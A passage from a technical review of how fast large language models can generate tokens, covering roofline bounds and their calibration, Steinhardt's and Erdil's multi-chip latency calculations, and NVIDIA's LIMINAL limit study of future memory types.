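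The method predicted prefill speed poorly. It divides a measured arithmetic rate by two operations per active weight, and its mean error on the held-out models was 19% on the MacBook, 22% on the Mac Studio and 108% on the RTX 5080. Qiu and colleagues call this a negative result. The test prompt had only 512 tokens. At the calculated limit for Ling-mini, the RTX 5080 could read it in about 12 milliseconds, so small fixed delays may have taken up much of the time. Timings on that card also varied by up to 39% between runs.

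### RooflineBench and the distance to the ceiling

Bi and colleagues measure a device's bandwidth and arithmetic rate to set the ceilings of a roofline diagram, then time a model on the device and plot the result. For an Apple M1 Pro, they drew both the theoretical and the measured ceilings. The measured ceilings meet at a ridge point of 35.8 FLOP per byte. They ran four small models with short and long prompts and short and long answers. Runs with long prompts and short answers came closest to the ridge point, while those with short prompts and long answers stayed far below it on the slope.

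A memory-bound program's score is its distance from the ridge point rather than from the roofline. A program that decodes a single sequence as fast as the memory allows still scores poorly, because decoding a single sequence never comes near the ridge point. Decode with 16-bit weights should come out near 1 FLOP per byte, but the plotted points for Qwen2.5 with short prompts and long answers lie below 0.04, so the operation and byte counts apparently don't cover the same work. The plots are reasonable evidence about which workloads use the hardware better, but they don't show how tight the bound is.

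### Where the lost time goes

Some of the loss is in the memory. The advertised bandwidth is the rate at which the memory channels can carry data, not counting the time the memory spends refreshing its cells or opening new rows. In the llama.cpp study, copy tests reached 70% of the advertised bandwidth on the MacBook, 73% on the Mac Studio and 83% on the RTX 5080.

Arithmetic units lose time when the work doesn't divide evenly. An NVIDIA chip contains many processors, and the software cuts each matrix multiplication into blocks and hands them out in waves. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with nine blocks on four processors. The third wave uses only one processor, so the job takes a third longer than if the work divided evenly. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that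 every wave starts with the arithmetic units waiting for data and ends with writing out results.

The roofline assumes that computation and memory access overlap perfectly, which also fails in practice. The server software vLLM runs its kernels (small programs that each do one operation) mostly one after another. Their times therefore add up, with the memory idle during compute-bound kernels and the arithmetic units idle during memory-bound ones.

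The CPU also takes time to launch kernels, pick the next token and decide which users' requests to run. For small models, according to Yao and colleagues, this work can take longer than the accelerator's. Bi and colleagues saw a related effect in versions of Qwen2.5 with 2 to 64 layers. The deeper versions reached higher arithmetic rates, which the team attributed to fixed overhead being a smaller part of a longer pass.

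Together these losses are large. Pandey and colleagues compared a plain roofline with vLLM's step times. The roofline was off by 57% for prefill and 40% for decode on the H100, and by 58% and 56% on the GB300. If the roofline time was always too short, as one would expect, a 57% error means prefill took about 2.3 times as long as the bound. Their own model includes the waves, the on-chip cache and the processor's overhead, and uses measured bandwidth. It reduced the errors to about 9% on the H100 and 17 to 20% on the GB300. Prefill was further from its bound than decode on both chips, although on paper it is the simple compute-bound case.

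### From a bound to a prediction

Calibrating the roofline takes less work than modelling every wave. *Bastion* (2026) compares predictions before and after calibration for two models with 8 billion weights. The uncorrected roofline followed the trend in time per pass but predicted times that were too low, with root-mean-square errors of 30.6 and 26.4 milliseconds. A straight-line correction, fitted separately for each chip and model, cut the errors to 3.1 and 3.5 milliseconds.

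Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles* describes CHEETAH, a larger model of this kind from the German company Aleph Alpha. It starts with a roofline for each layer and adds processor overhead and communication between chips. Calibration then lowers each hardware rate by an efficiency factor, and some of these factors come from known results. For example, DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix multiplication code, reaches about 1,550 of the H100's 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 78%. That factor alone would lower the limit for Llama 3 70B from 14,200 tokens per second to about 11,100.

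Schreiber fitted the efficiency factors for one model, DeepSeek-V3, and kept them fixed while the batch size and number of chips changed. He compared the results with his own measurements on two and four servers of H100s and with published figures for larger systems. The calibrated performance model follows the measured speeds over batch sizes that span three orders of magnitude, and it predicts where the bottleneck moves. He shows this in charts but doesn't give a numerical error. He acknowledges that efficiency changes with batch size and text length, which constant factors can't reproduce.

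He still describes CHEETAH's absolute numbers as a theoretical speed ceiling, which is true of the formula only when every efficiency factor is set to 1. Once the factors come from measurements, the result depends on how good the current software is, and a better kernel could beat it without breaking any physical limit. The same is true of Epoch AI's estimate of the output of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which is fitted to InferenceX benchmark data. Yang and colleagues instead keep the datasheet peaks in their simulator so that today's software doesn't limit the designs it explores, and they leave calibration against measured systems to future work.

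The idea of combining a roofline with a learned correction goes back at least to 2024, when Imai, Nakazawa and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Inference Latency*, reported up to 80% lower mean squared error on vLLM than with regression alone. Yao and colleagues apply it to each kernel separately:

t = max(t_roof × η, t₀)

Here t_roof is the roofline time, η is an efficiency factor of at least 1, and t₀ is the time it takes to launch any kernel. The roofline part scales automatically to a new chip, so only η has to be learned. They learned it from timings on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, H200 and L40S, and then predicted kernel times on the newer GB200 from its datasheet. The mean error was 12%, compared with 22% for NeuSight, an earlier method given the same roofline. After they timed kernels on the GB200 itself, the error fell to 3.8%.

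Whole requests are harder to predict than kernels. With the GB200 timings included, the median error was 6% for the time per output token and 14% for the time to the first token. For the worst 1% of requests, the error in the time to the first token was 81% or more, and the largest errors came from prompts of 19,000 to 23,000 tokens. The error for throughput was only 3%, but under light load a server's throughput equals the rate at which requests arrive, so any model that predicts the server will keep up gets it right. When the server was saturated, the error rose to 8%.

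Two further studies suggest that the uncorrected formula has the right structure even where its predictions are inaccurate. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) fitted one set of correction factors to many combinations of models and chips. Of the arithmetic and memory terms, the fit gave nonzero weight only to arithmetic in prefill and memory traffic in decode, as the roofline predicts. *WattGPU* (2026) used a baseline that estimated the time per token as the time to read all the 16-bit weights once. The baseline's median error was at least three times that of a trained predictor, but the baseline ranked chips outside the predictor's training data at least as well.

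## One model split across many chips: the Steinhardt and Erdil calculations

A single H100 can't generate more than 48 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3 70B, because reading the weights takes 20.7 milliseconds. Two chips that each hold half the weights can read them in half that time. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked how short one forward pass can be if chips are plentiful. He focused on the time per pass rather than the number of passes a cluster can run in parallel because, he reasoned, if AI systems end up doing research, the time per pass affects how fast the research goes. He later used his answer in a forecast for 2030.

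For a model with 70 billion weights, Steinhardt calculated 0.7 milliseconds. Ege Erdil's 2025 calculation for Epoch AI gives 4.3 milliseconds for a model of the same size. The gap is mainly due to the time chips spend waiting for each other.

### Cutting a matrix into blocks

A forward pass is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Steinhardt calculated the shortest time in which a cluster can do one of them, then multiplied that time by the number in the series.

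An A100, the NVIDIA data-centre chip before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it needs about 28 microseconds for the arithmetic of multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the inputs for a batch of 256 sequences. If the matrix is split into four 2,048 × 2,048 blocks, each on its own chip, each chip needs only half of the input numbers and does a quarter of the arithmetic, which takes 7 microseconds. Reading its block from memory also takes about 7 microseconds, and moving the inputs and outputs over a 400 GB/s network takes 5. If all three overlap, the multiplication runs four times as fast. At the end, chips whose blocks lie in the same row of the matrix have to add up their partial results. This step is called an all-reduce when each of them receives the total.

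For blocks of m × m numbers, a batch of b sequences and 2 bytes per number, each chip takes in and sends out 4mb bytes, moves 4mb + 2m² bytes to or from memory, and does 2m²b operations. The time for one multiplication is therefore

t = max(4mb / B_net, (4mb + 2m²) / M, 2m²b / C)

where C is the arithmetic rate, M the memory bandwidth (B in the single-chip formulas) and B_net the network bandwidth. This is the roofline with a third term for the network.

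Steinhardt first looked for the shortest time at full utilisation, which means that arithmetic must take at least as long as the other two terms. The network term then requires m ≥ 2C / B_net, and the memory term requires 2/m + 1/b ≤ M/C. Within these limits, the smaller m²b is, the shorter the time. With a fast network only the memory condition matters, and m²b is smallest when m = b = 3C/M. Putting that into 2m²b / C gives

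t = 54C² / M³

If the network bandwidth is less than two thirds of the memory bandwidth, m can't go below 2C / B_net, and the smallest batch is C / (M − B_net). The time is then 8C² / (B_net² (M − B_net)).

Chips usually come in machines of eight or so, with much faster links inside a machine than between machines. Steinhardt counts the inside links as free. If the g chips of a machine work on neighbouring blocks in a √g × √g grid, they need to exchange data with other machines only along the edges of the grid, so each chip in effect gets B_net / √g of the machine's bandwidth. The network-bound time becomes

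t = 8C²g / (B_net² (M − B_net / √g))

For eight A100s with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth each and a network of 2 TB/s per machine, the first formula gives 0.7 microseconds and the second 1.2. The second applies because the network is the bottleneck at any speed below 3.8 TB/s. Steinhardt then allowed for real utilisation of 30 to 50% and a delay of about 1.5 microseconds, and got 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. By his count, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model that DeepMind trained in 2022, needs 160 multiplications in series, so a pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which would give one user about 1,400 tokens per second.

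Neither formula includes the matrix width. A wider model therefore needs more chips but takes no longer to run, and only extra layers slow it down.

The result depends heavily on the network. According to Epoch AI, a DGX H100 server has eight network cards of 50 GB/s each, or 400 GB/s per machine. With that bandwidth, Steinhardt's formula gives 21 microseconds per multiplication for his A100s, or 3.4 milliseconds for Chinchilla, before any delay. He noted that a better way to split the matrices would shorten the pass and that a bottleneck he had left out would lengthen it, so his figure is an estimate of the limit and not a strict bound.

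### Trading utilisation for speed

A cluster can run a model faster if its owner accepts that arithmetic units will sit idle part of the time. Dividing both the block size m and the batch size b by k cuts the arithmetic per chip by a factor of k³, but cuts the traffic over the network and from memory by only k². Traffic now limits the speed, so the multiplication takes 1/k² of the time at 1/k of the utilisation, and each token uses k times as much chip time. For k = 2, the model runs four times as fast at twice the cost per token. Each copy of the model needs four times as many chips and serves half as many users, so serving the same number of users takes eight times as many chips.

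If this rule held without limit, companies could sell extremely fast models at moderate prices, but early measurements already showed a worse trade. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model, on up to 256 TPU v4 chips, using the best combinations of batch size and chip count. With a batch of 512, each token took 94 milliseconds at 33% utilisation. With a batch of 64, it took 28 milliseconds at 14%. Utilisation fell by a factor of 2.4, so the rule predicts a 5.6-fold gain in speed. The actual gain was 3.3-fold, and part of it came from storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16.

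Steinhardt recognised that the rule has a limit. He estimated the memory and network delay at 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication but otherwise left it out of his analysis. On his A100 figures, a multiplication at full utilisation takes only 1.2 microseconds, so the delay leaves little room for the rule to hold.

### The best number of chips

Erdil added the delay from communication between chips. Before a chip can start on the next matrix, it needs partial results from other chips, and even a tiny message takes time to arrive. In a ring of R chips, an all-reduce passes data around the ring twice, which takes 2(R − 1) hops. Erdil estimated that each hop takes 1 microsecond, based on an NVIDIA engineer's account of the company's communication library. When a model runs on many chips (n), cutting the matrices along both dimensions works best, so each all-reduce involves about √n chips and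 takes 2(√n − 1) microseconds.

An ordinary transformer layer has four multiplications in series. Attention needs one to make the queries, keys and values and another to combine the results of the heads, and the feed-forward part needs two more. Each ends in an all-reduce. The time per token on n chips is then

t(n) = 2a(√n − 1) + r / n

where a = n_layers × n_reduce × t_hop (the number of layers, all-reduces per layer and time per hop), and r = pN / M is the time one chip would need to read all N weights at p bytes each. Arithmetic doesn't appear because it fits within the reading time up to the critical batch size. This simple version assumes short texts and unlimited network bandwidth.

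The first term grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks, so there is a best number of chips even for someone with unlimited money. The derivative is zero when a / √n = r / n², which gives

n = (r / a)^(2/3)

With that many chips, the time per token is

t_min = 3 (n_layers × n_reduce × t_hop)^(2/3) × (pN / M)^(1/3) − 2 × n_layers × n_reduce × t_hop

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a is 0.32 milliseconds. At 16 bits its weights take up 141 GB, which an H100 would read in 42.8 milliseconds at Erdil's 3.3 TB/s. The ratio r / a is 134, the best number of chips is 26, and the shortest time is 4.27 milliseconds, or 234 tokens per second. The table follows from the same formula. (The row for one chip ignores that the weights don't fit.)

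| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Waiting for other chips (ms) | Speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 0 | 23 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 88 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 153 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 218 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |

The k² rule stops holding here. Going from 16 chips to 64 cuts reading time by 2.0 milliseconds but adds 2.6 milliseconds of waiting, so the model runs slower on four times as many chips. Bandwidth limits alone don't produce such a turning point. In Pope and colleagues' formula for network traffic, communication time falls as 1/√n when both dimensions of the matrices are split, and they concluded that adding chips keeps helping.

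Erdil's results for five models on H100s, all with four all-reduces per layer, are:

| Model | Best number of chips | Shortest time per token (ms) | Highest speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 1.0 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 4.3 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 6.8 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 11.6 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (architecture from an unofficial 2023 report) | 173 | 17.9 | 56 |

The speed for PaLM is too low to be an upper bound. Erdil points out that PaLM computes attention and the feed-forward part of a layer in parallel, which can cut the number of sequential all-reduces from four to two. With two all-reduces, the formula gives 135 tokens per second on about 124 chips.

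He also mentions, but sets aside, that all the limits would rise if each chip loaded the next weights from main memory into its on-chip cache while waiting for the network. On 26 H100s, each chip's share of a Llama 3 70B layer is 68 MB, and the cache holds about 50 MB. If the chips filled it during every wait, the time per token would drop to about 3.1 milliseconds and the speed would rise to about 330 tokens per second, 40% above the 234 in the table. Some software already loads weights during all-reduces, so 234 is not a strict upper bound either.

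The formula shows which hardware improvements matter. Doubling the memory bandwidth raises the limit for Llama 3 70B from 234 to 307 tokens per second, while halving the hop time instead raises it to 361. Groq's own inference chips offer a rough check. They have up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. Speed grows with roughly the cube root of bandwidth, so Groq should be about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 data from the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis, it was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider on NVIDIA chips.

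### Why the two answers differ

Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B both have about 70 billion weights and 80 layers, yet Erdil's estimate for the time of a pass is six times Steinhardt's. A factor of two comes from counting four multiplications per layer instead of two. The other factor of three comes from the time per multiplication, which is 13 microseconds in Erdil's calculation and 4 to 5 in Steinhardt's. Eight of Erdil's 13 microseconds are delay, which grows with the number of chips in his calculation, while Steinhardt assumed a constant 1.5 microseconds.

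Their chip counts appear to differ even more. Steinhardt estimated that matrices 8,192 to 16,384 wide would need 512 to 2,048 A100s, while Erdil's optimum for Llama 3 70B, which is 8,192 wide, is 26 H100s. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because Steinhardt's estimate omits a factor of 2 that his detailed derivation includes in the block size. Including it makes the blocks bigger and lowers the range to about 86 to 345 chips.

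The rest of the difference arises because the two counts are defined differently. Steinhardt's count is the number of chips that gives the shortest pass while keeping every chip fully busy. If communication had no delay, an owner who accepted lower utilisation could keep adding chips. Erdil's count is the number beyond which the model gets slower. For Llama 3 70B on A100s with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, his formula gives an optimum of 37 chips, at 5.2 milliseconds per token. The time rises to 6.1 milliseconds with 86 chips and 14 milliseconds with 512, although for groups that large an engineer would replace the ring with a tree of links, which has less delay.

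### The square-root rule

For large models, the last term of the minimum-time formula is small, so the time grows roughly as n_layers^(2/3) × N^(1/3). If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of N, as it approximately did in the family of models around Chinchilla, the time grows roughly as N^(1/6) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2). A dense model with four times as many weights should then run at half the speed.

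Erdil tested this on the best times that Pope and colleagues reached with PaLM, which were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11.1 and 32.9 for the other two. The agreement is very good over the whole range, but the time grew faster than the square root between the two smaller models and more slowly between the two larger ones. Pope and colleagues list slightly shorter times for the two larger models, 11.4 and 28.4 milliseconds, and Erdil probably read his from their chart. Pope and colleagues had already estimated an approximately square-root relationship from that chart, so Erdil's derivation explains a known pattern.

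The rule concerns ratios between models, so it can hold even when the predicted absolute speeds are far off. The fastest PaLM 540B setup used 64 chips, each with 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and together they could read the 8-bit weights in 7 milliseconds. With two all-reduces per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, Erdil's formula adds 3.3 milliseconds of waiting. The measured time was 2.8 times the 10.3-millisecond total.

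In 2024, according to Artificial Analysis, Fireworks was the fastest provider on NVIDIA chips, generating about 400 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B and 150 with Llama 3 70B, a ratio of 2.7. The square-root rule predicts 3.0, closer than the 4.1 predicted by the formula it comes from. The formula's prediction is higher because the larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one 32, a larger increase than the fourth root of the size ratio.

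### Speed against cost per token

In the simple model, using the number of chips that gives the highest speed costs only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it ignores network bandwidth. Each user in a batch adds data to every all-reduce. For a model 10,000 numbers wide and a batch of 100 per chip, the transfer adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce in a DGX H100. Fast service therefore needs batches below the critical batch size, which leave arithmetic capacity unused and make each token more expensive.

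His full model includes this transfer time, the reading of KV caches, attention arithmetic and mixture-of-experts models. It also replaces the 1-microsecond hop with delays from the source code of NVIDIA's communication library. An all-reduce now takes

6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (chips per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(servers)

and launching each multiplication takes another 4 microseconds. He assumes that real chips sustain 70% of their peak arithmetic rate and 75% of their memory bandwidth. A program then tries combinations of chip count and batch size, and keeps the fastest for each cost.

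The table gives his results for H100s rented at $2 per hour. They assume speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them. The "best value" columns show the setup that maximises speed^α divided by price. Here α describes how much customers care about speed, and Erdil chose it so that the results matched what providers actually offered. (The text of the paper puts α at about 3, the caption of this table at 4.)

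| Model | Highest speed (tokens/s) | Chips | Best-value speed (tokens/s) | Chips | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

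DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many weights as Llama 3 70B but a higher top speed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so at a batch size of 1 the chips read only a small share of its weights. With 247 users they read most of the weights, and the best-value setup needs 54 chips instead of 14.

Erdil opens his paper by asking whether it would be good or bad to serve the 16-bit Llama 3 70B on one DGX H100 at 70 tokens per second and 15% utilisation. With α = 3 and no speculative decoding, the best-value setup in his model is eight chips with a batch of 127, which runs at 69 tokens per second and uses 15% of peak arithmetic. According to the model, a provider at this point could therefore improve speed only by giving up some utilisation, or the reverse, unless it changed the method.

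Newer chips have lowered the cost of fast service much more than they have raised top speeds. For 8-bit Llama 3 70B without speculative decoding, the top speed is 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s (two generations before the H100), 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s.

Long texts make inference more expensive because the chips must read the KV cache for each new token. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 KB per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens has a 36 GB cache. At batch sizes above 7, the caches are larger than the model's weights. Reading the cache to generate a million tokens takes an H100 about three hours, which costs $6.06. Using more chips doesn't lower this cost, since ten chips finish in a tenth of the time but cost ten times as much per hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token, which reduces the cost to around $1. For that model, Erdil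 expects attention arithmetic to become the limit at around ten thousand tokens.

A model can also be split by pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. This doesn't shorten the time per token, because a token still has to go through the layers in order. Epoch AI sees no reason to use it in decode except to fit a large model into memory. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, so above about 42 tokens per second the chips have spare memory, and running separate copies of the model is better.

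Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism*, found pipelines useful when prompts are long and answers short, or when users need the first token quickly. They compared setups that spread one copy of the model over all the available chips, so their results don't test Epoch AI's claim that separate copies do better.

### Comparing the model with real systems

The providers' speeds for Llama 3 are consistent with the simple model. They reach 400 tokens per second for the 8B version, which is 41% of the limit, and 150 for the 70B version, which is 64%. The full model should be more accurate, but without speculative decoding it rules out the combination of speed and price that the leading provider of Llama 3 70B offered, even with 8-bit weights.

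Erdil concludes that the provider was probably using speculative decoding or something similar, which he estimates can halve the time per token. In a footnote he allows that providers may instead have faster communication software than NVIDIA's library. Later measurements make this quite plausible. Erdil's formula gives 15.2 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight chips in one server. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) timed the all-reduce code in the server software vLLM on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. It took 5.1 microseconds for the 8 KB messages that a small model sends at a batch size of 1.

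Of those 5.1 microseconds, 3.15 went to checking that every chip had its data ready at the start and that the results had arrived at the end. The team's version, SiFAR, has the network switch do the adding, so each chip receives only the total. It alternates between two memory buffers, which removes the check at the end. It also starts fetching data before the other chips have confirmed they are ready, and repeats the step if one was not. With eight chips, about a third of these early starts failed, but the repeats reduced the gain in token speed by only 1.6 percentage points. An all-reduce with SiFAR took 2.4 microseconds.

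The full model therefore describes what a provider could do with NVIDIA's standard library at the time, and better software can run faster than it predicts. The 70% and 75% efficiencies work like the calibration factors in other performance models, and Erdil chose α to match the providers, although he writes that he did not fit the model to data or adjust it with fudge factors.

The simple model is more accurate for delay. With Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s, all-reduces took 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds per token, or 0.43 milliseconds. Erdil's formula of 2(√n − 1) microseconds per all-reduce, with four all-reduces in each of 32 layers, gives 0.47 milliseconds. The agreement is partly luck, because the real program did two all-reduces per layer among all eight chips instead of the four among smaller groups in Erdil's model.

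One H200 needed 2.73 milliseconds per token. Even without any all-reduces, eight would have needed about 1.0, which is only 2.7 times as fast. Taneja and colleagues attribute such losses to delays inside the chip, memory that runs below its full bandwidth and the time it takes to launch programs. With SiFAR, the eight chips generated 18.6% more tokens per second than before. The gain shrank to 10.2% at a batch size of 4, where arithmetic and attention take up more of each step.

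The best number of chips also depends on how the delay grows with n. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, assume that it grows in proportion to n − 1 instead of √n − 1. They measured communication at 30 to 40% of decode time. With the reading time of Llama 3 70B, two all-reduces per layer and a delay of 1 microsecond, their formula gives an optimum of 16 chips and 197 tokens per second, compared with Erdil's 26 chips and 234 tokens per second.

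SiFAR's all-reduce slows only slightly as chips are added, from 2.36 microseconds with two chips to 2.39 with four and 2.44 with eight. If the delay stayed that flat, the time per token would keep falling with every added chip, and no number of chips would be optimal. But Taneja and colleagues measured this only inside one server, where all eight chips share the same fast switches. Erdil's best setup for Llama 3 70B takes more than three such servers, and in his full model each doubling of the number of servers in an all-reduce adds 10 microseconds.

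## Chips not yet built: NVIDIA's limit study of token generation

Erdil's simple formula gives Llama 3 70B a top speed of 234 tokens per second, on 26 H100s. Also in 2025, NVIDIA researchers Michael Davies, Neal Crago, Karthikeyan Sankaralingam and Christos Kozyrakis calculated about 2,100 tokens per second for the same model on 128 chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* describes their performance model, LIMINAL, which they used to study how fast decode could become on current hardware and on chips not yet built.

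### The equation

LIMINAL reduces a chip to its arithmetic rate, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the delay when it exchanges results with other chips. One decode step takes

t = max(t_compute, t_memory) + t_exposed

The first term is the roofline time for all the chips together, with a separate, lower arithmetic rate for steps such as normalisation that are not matrix multiplications. The exposed time is the time that chips spend waiting for each other with nothing else to do, and it comes on top:

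t_exposed = t_sync × synchronisations per layer × number of layers

A synchronisation is any step, such as an all-reduce, in which chips must exchange results before continuing. The team counts three per layer. Each takes 200 nanoseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger group. These figures come from fast existing links, including chips that use CXL, a standard for connecting processors and memory. If the model is also split into pipeline stages, each handover between stages adds 100 nanoseconds.

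To generate each token with Llama 3 70B at 8 bits and a text of 4,096 tokens, the chips have to read 69.5 GB of weights and 0.7 GB of cache. A group of 128 chips, each with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, does this in 0.137 milliseconds. The 240 synchronisations take another 0.360 milliseconds, so the chips spend 72% of the step waiting. At 0.497 milliseconds per step, the group can generate 2,010 tokens per second. The team reports 2,059, probably because it divided binary gigabytes by decimal terabytes.

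### Five kinds of memory

The baseline chip resembles NVIDIA's Blackwell and uses HBM3e, a version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) beside the processor, and HBM4 is its next generation. 3D-stacked DRAM sits directly on top of the processor, which allows more connections but leaves less room for data. SRAM, the memory used for on-chip caches, is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that a chip relying on it alone holds very little data. A wafer-scale chip is a whole silicon wafer left uncut. The team's version joins 25 chip-sized areas, which can synchronise in 800 nanoseconds.

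The last two columns follow from the first three, with Llama 3 405B at 8 bits.

| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Arithmetic rate (PFLOP/s) | Time to read all of it | Chips to hold Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 | 96 | 2.25 | 24 ms | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 | 2.25 | 10.7 ms | 3 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 | 36 | 2.25 | 1.2 ms | 12 |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.004 ms | 793 |
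| Wafer-scale | 2,250 | 11 | 28.13 | 0.005 ms | 37 |

Two of these designs now have close counterparts. According to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog post on the economics of inference, NVIDIA's Rubin generation has 288 GB of memory and 20 TB/s of bandwidth, both slightly higher than in the HBM4 row. NVIDIA lists its Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 SRAM chips, at 128 GB, 40,000 TB/s and 315 PFLOP/s. That is 0.5 GB, 156 TB/s and 1.2 PFLOP/s per chip, about the same as the team's SRAM chip but with a third more bandwidth.

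### How fast the HBM3e systems could run

The table gives the highest per-user speeds at a batch size of 1 for texts of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 / 378 | 1,200 / 990 | 2,100 / 1,900 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 / 80 | 290 / 271 | 776 / 743 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 / 52 | 196 / 195 | 661 / 657 |

Sixteen times as many chips make the smaller Llama only 4.2 times as fast, because the waiting time does not shrink. The larger Llama becomes nine times as fast because it has more data to read. The team concluded from these numbers that no HBM3-based system can reach 1,000 tokens per second for one user on Llama 3 405B or DeepSeek-V3 when the text is long.

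The conclusion was wrong for DeepSeek-V3. The formula assumed that generating each token requires reading all 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *Serving Intelligence*, a later set of slides by Sankaralingam, corrects this and gives limits of 522 tokens per second on 8 chips, ten times the earlier figure, and 2,400 on 128. The Llama figures hardly changed, so the 1,000-token barrier still applies to Llama 3 405B.

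Even the corrected limit is probably too low. The slides count 61 billion active weights, but the layer sizes the team lists for DeepSeek-V3 add up to about 37 billion. The slides also put the total at 694 billion instead of 671 billion, which suggests that both counts include the same 23 billion or so extra weights. With 37 billion active weights, LIMINAL's formula gives a limit of more than 700 tokens per second on 8 chips. The error matters much less on 128 chips, because synchronisation takes most of the time.

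Serving several users at once reduces each user's speed only slightly in this model. On 128 chips, Llama 3 70B can generate 2,059 tokens per second for one user or 1,913 each for what must be 32 users, with almost thirty times the output per watt. When caches fill the memory, the system produces 822,000 tokens per second in total, but each user gets only 42. The 32-user setup is 46 times as fast for each user but produces a thirteenth of that total.

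Measured systems lose far more output than LIMINAL's modeled systems when per-user speed rises. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report benchmarks of GPUs (the processors that NVIDIA and AMD sell for AI), raising per-user speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts each GPU's output about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The models and texts differ from LIMINAL's, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a July 2026 snapshot, NVIDIA's B200 produces 117 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro when each user gets 100, so there is barely more than one user per GPU.

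### Where faster memory stops helping

If reading took no time at all, Llama 3 70B would still need its 240 synchronisations. At 1.5 microseconds each, they limit the speed to 2,778 tokens per second whatever the memory. The next table applies LIMINAL's equation to 128 chips of each type with a text of 4,096 tokens. (The 128 SRAM chips can't hold either model, so the weights would have to be spread over several groups that work one after another. This leaves the reading time per token unchanged.)

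| Memory | Llama 3 70B (tokens/s) | Llama 3 405B (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 2,010 | 740 |
| HBM4 | 2,560 | 1,350 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 2,640 | 1,490 |
| SRAM | 2,740 | 1,680 |
| Infinitely fast | 2,780 | 1,760 |

HBM4 nearly doubles the speed of the larger model. Moving from HBM4 to SRAM increases bandwidth 6.5 times but speed by 25%. This agrees with the team's finding that doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of HBM3 helps a great deal, while further increases help less and less.

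Slow links between chips do more harm when memory is faster. For Llama 3 405B with a 128,000-token text, 128 HBM3e chips generate tokens faster than eight chips that synchronise in 200 nanoseconds, as long as each synchronisation among the 128 takes less than about 34 microseconds. With SRAM bandwidth, that threshold falls to about 1.4 microseconds, above which eight chips would be faster if eight could hold the model.

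The first version of the paper concludes that 10,000 tokens per second per user requires smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that produce tokens in parallel. For Llama 3 70B, that speed leaves 100 microseconds per token, or 0.42 microseconds per synchronisation if memory reads take no time. LIMINAL allows groups of fewer than 16 chips to synchronise in half that time, so the limit depends partly on the 1.5 microseconds assumed for large groups. It also depends on the model. Sankaralingam later gives 5,000 tokens per second on 128 HBM3 GPUs for gpt-oss-120b, which has only 5 billion active weights, and raises the speed at which new algorithms become necessary to 50,000. At that speed, Llama 3 70B would have to finish each synchronisation in 83 nanoseconds.

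### From 234 to 2,059

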